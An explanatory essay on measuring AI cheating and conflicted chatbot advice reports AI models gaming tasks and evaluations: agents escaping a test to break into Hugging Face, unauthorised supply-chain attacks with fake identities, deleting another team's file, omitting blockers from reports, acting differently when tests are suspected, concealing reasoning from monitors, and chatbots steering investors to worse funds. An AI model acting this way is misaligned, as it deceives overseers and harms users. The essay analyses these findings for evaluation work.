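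Some 2026 models still do badly on such tests. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models from many developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November, scores of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are ways of manipulating users. These results cover only one model, so identifying a trend would require results for older models on the same questions.

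### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

Developers have also tried to stop models from cheating on programming and other computer tasks. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the problem became public in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers.

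OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct.

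It is unclear how much of this improvement came from a better reward. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits changes ranging from the data used in the earliest stage of training to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Astra was also a more capable model. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, as with the British reforms that all took effect on one day. OpenAI could isolate the effect of grading by training two copies of Astra that differed only in their grading.

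An outside test gave the opposite result. Before Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked it to complete simulated cybersecurity evaluations with the filters that block harmful cyber activity turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target depends on. For example, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers.

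The two results can both be right. OpenAI's training may have corrected Astra's behavior in situations like the company's own test but left it unchanged, or made it worse, in others, as happened with the models that behaved well in chat but not in agent tasks. Greater skill may also have contributed, because a model that cannot plan a supply-chain attack will rarely attempt one. In either case, the fall from 48% to 0% applies to one kind of situation and is a poor guide to how Astra behaves in general.

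### Cheating rates across developers

Gray Swan's tracker compares 20 models on the same reward hacking test. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that each variant runs five times. A model cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

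| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. Such large differences on identical tasks suggest that training with rewards does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Models from the same company also differ widely, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. But the tracker tests finished models, so it cannot show which changes in training made some of them more honest. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon also differ in much more than their rewards, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of correcting the rewards.

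The averages can mask frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A company that used the model mainly for work like that scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests.

A model's low rate of cheating may also depend on how the agents around it behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's work had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

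The habit carried over when Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of what teammates had done. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. The agents resemble the Haifa parents, who learned from the fine how little would happen if they were late. The result also suggests that even after a developer improves a model's training, the model can still behave badly if it is put to work among agents that cheat.

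### Fewer improper actions, more unreported obstacles

GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, may be a case of displacement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

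A reward could produce this pattern. Suppose a model needs a missing file to finish a report, and a grader scores its options as follows.

| What the model does | Score under the old grader | Score under a stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the file from a folder it has no permission to open | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hands in an incomplete report without mentioning the gap | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hands in an incomplete report and explains the gap | 0.4 | 0.4 |

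The stricter grader stops the break-in, but the next best score goes to a model that leaves information out of its report. The adviser responded in the same way by switching from the bond to the own-brand fund. To get an honest report, the developers would have to score it above one with omissions, which requires a grader that can detect what is missing.

OpenAI has not shown that this is what happened, and brevity is another plausible cause. The company advertises that GPT-6.2 does demanding work with fewer output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). A model that has learned to write less may leave out awkward details as well as padding. That would still be a side effect of training, much like the rise in confidence when Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers.

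Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions, which may return when customers use GPT-6.2 with instructions of their own.

### Models that suspect a test

These rates are harder to interpret when a model can tell that someone is testing it. For example, a model might cheat on 20% of tasks when it suspects nothing but on only 1% when it suspects a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the system card's main findings include more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

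- If it suspects half of the tests, it will cheat in 10.5% of them.
- If it suspects nine tests in ten, it will cheat in 2.9% of them.

The measured rate falls by almost three quarters, while the model cheats its real users as often as before. Mowshowitz therefore argues that similar scores from one version to the next mean that developers are losing ground. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because a model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise the measured rate. A model that realises a cyberattack is simulated may attack more freely because nobody will get hurt, which could explain part of what AISI saw.

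Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn the answers from training data, but a model may still detect that a scenario looks artificial.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. In its July 2026 work on cheating, AISI used a second model to read all of the tested model's reasoning and actions, and called its results lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If two models each cheat in 10% of runs, but the monitor catches 90% of one model's cheating and 50% of the other's, their measured rates will be 9% and 5%.

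Evidence from actions is less affected by this problem, because if an agent deletes another team's file, the file is gone whatever the agent wrote beforehand. The large gaps in Gray Swan's table are therefore probably real, but a drop of a few percentage points between two versions of the same model could easily come from better concealment or more frequent suspicion.

### A chatbot that promotes a fund

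AI models have begun to do the work of the advisers covered by the commission bans. In a survey of 836 British retail investors, cited by Greubel and colleagues at the University of Bayreuth, 54% had used AI to get information about investments, and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Greubel and colleagues tested what happens when an AI adviser has something to sell.

They recruited people online in April and May 2026 to play investors. Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into a share index in each of six periods. The investor then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units on every purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

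For any given payment, one fund was better whatever the market did. With 50 units a period, the 9% fund leaves the investor with (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 of each payment and the 3% fund leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7, before any market gains or losses. With 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. The 9% fund is better for anyone investing up to 66 units a period, and the 3% fund for anyone investing more. This avoids the usual difficulty of judging advice, since no investor could have a good reason to want the worse fund.

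A random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. Some investors talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, that was told to promote that fund but not how to do so. For others, the chatbot belonged to "their bank", and the participant playing the bank earned £2.50 if the investor followed the recommendation. The remaining advisers were people who earned the same £2.50 themselves. Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

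| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person with no special training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots influenced investors more than the untrained advisers did, whether they promoted the better fund or the worse one. It is less certain that they influenced investors more than the professionals did, because only 200 investors had a professional adviser, and the difference when both promoted the worse fund could be due to chance.

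Biased advice harmed people who would have chosen well without it. Among investors for whom the 3% fund was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, perhaps because people tend to look for a low management fee. Only about 48% chose it when a chatbot promoted the 9% fund. Good advice helped most where looking for a low fee misleads people. Among investors for whom the 9% fund was better, 28.1% chose it without advice, compared with 74.4% after the neutral chatbot recommended it and 85.6% after the bank's chatbot did.

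The chatbots and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors and used broadly similar arguments, so Greubel and colleagues suggest that the chatbots argued better. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' advice at 6.2 out of 9 for persuasiveness and the human advice at 4.7, and this difference accounts for much of the gap in influence. But GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbots' advice, and it may rate its own style more highly.

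Disclosure did not protect investors. They knew that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, yet they followed its chatbot as readily as the neutral one. The British rules on disclosing commission failed too, but the warning here left out which fund earned the bonus. A more specific warning might have worked better, since users of British platforms seemed to give less weight to recommendations of own-brand funds, where they could see that the platform gained.

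### When the instruction to sell is removed

In a small test within the same experiment, Greubel and colleagues removed the conflict by asking GPT-5 mini to identify the better fund instead of promoting one. It was right for 99% of 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts. The chatbots that recommended the worse fund had therefore been able to find the better one, and the bias disappeared once the model was no longer told to promote a fund.

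That is a far more complete recovery than Chen and Gesche saw in human advisers, who kept much of their bias after losing the bonus. GPT-5 mini probably recovered more fully because its conflict of interest came only from a few sentences in its instructions, and nobody had trained it to sell the worse fund. An assistant whose developers had rewarded it for sales would be more like an adviser who had earned commissions for years, and deleting instructions would not undo that training.

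Each run of the check also began with a new conversation. A harder test would have the chatbot promote the worse fund to a client for several messages, then withdraw the instruction and have the client ask again. The chatbot might defend what it had already said. Vaid's agents give some reason to expect this, since what they had seen earlier still affected how they behaved on a new problem.

The researchers also did not give this neutral advice to investors. If investors had trusted it as much as they trusted the neutral chatbot's promotions, about 87% would have chosen the better fund. With a chatbot that promotes each fund half the time, about 61% choose the better fund, slightly fewer than with no advice.

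### Advertising and sales commission

An assistant that carries advertising, or takes a share of the sales it generates, has the same conflict of interest as the bank's chatbot. Greubel and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of this conflict. Salvi and colleagues found that persuasive chatbots led people to select sponsored products more often, and that disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. Wu and colleagues found that commercial incentives could make models favour more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict.

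The simplest way to separate payment from recommendations is to keep the model from knowing who pays. The company can choose the advertisements with another system and show them beside the answer. GPT-5 mini's results suggest that a model with no instruction to sell will give good advice, at least on a problem it can solve by calculation.

Payment can still influence the model's advice through training. If the company later rewards the model when users buy something, the model may learn to recommend whatever sells, even without instructions to do so or information about the commission. GPT-4o similarly learned to flatter users without OpenAI telling it to. To keep payment from influencing advice, a company would therefore have to exclude purchases and ad clicks from the model's rewards as well as its instructions.

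Charging every seller the same percentage would remove only part of the conflict. At 5%, the company earns £10 when a user buys a £200 coffee machine, £2 when the user buys a £40 one, and nothing when the assistant tells the user that their old machine only needs cleaning. British advisers who charge a percentage of the amount invested have the same reason not to recommend that a client pay off a mortgage.

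Outsiders could look for such a bias by asking an assistant the same questions before and after a seller starts paying, while prices and products stay the same. To find out whether the bias outlasts the payments, they would have to ask again after the seller stops paying, first with the model unchanged and then after the company has retrained it without the sales data.
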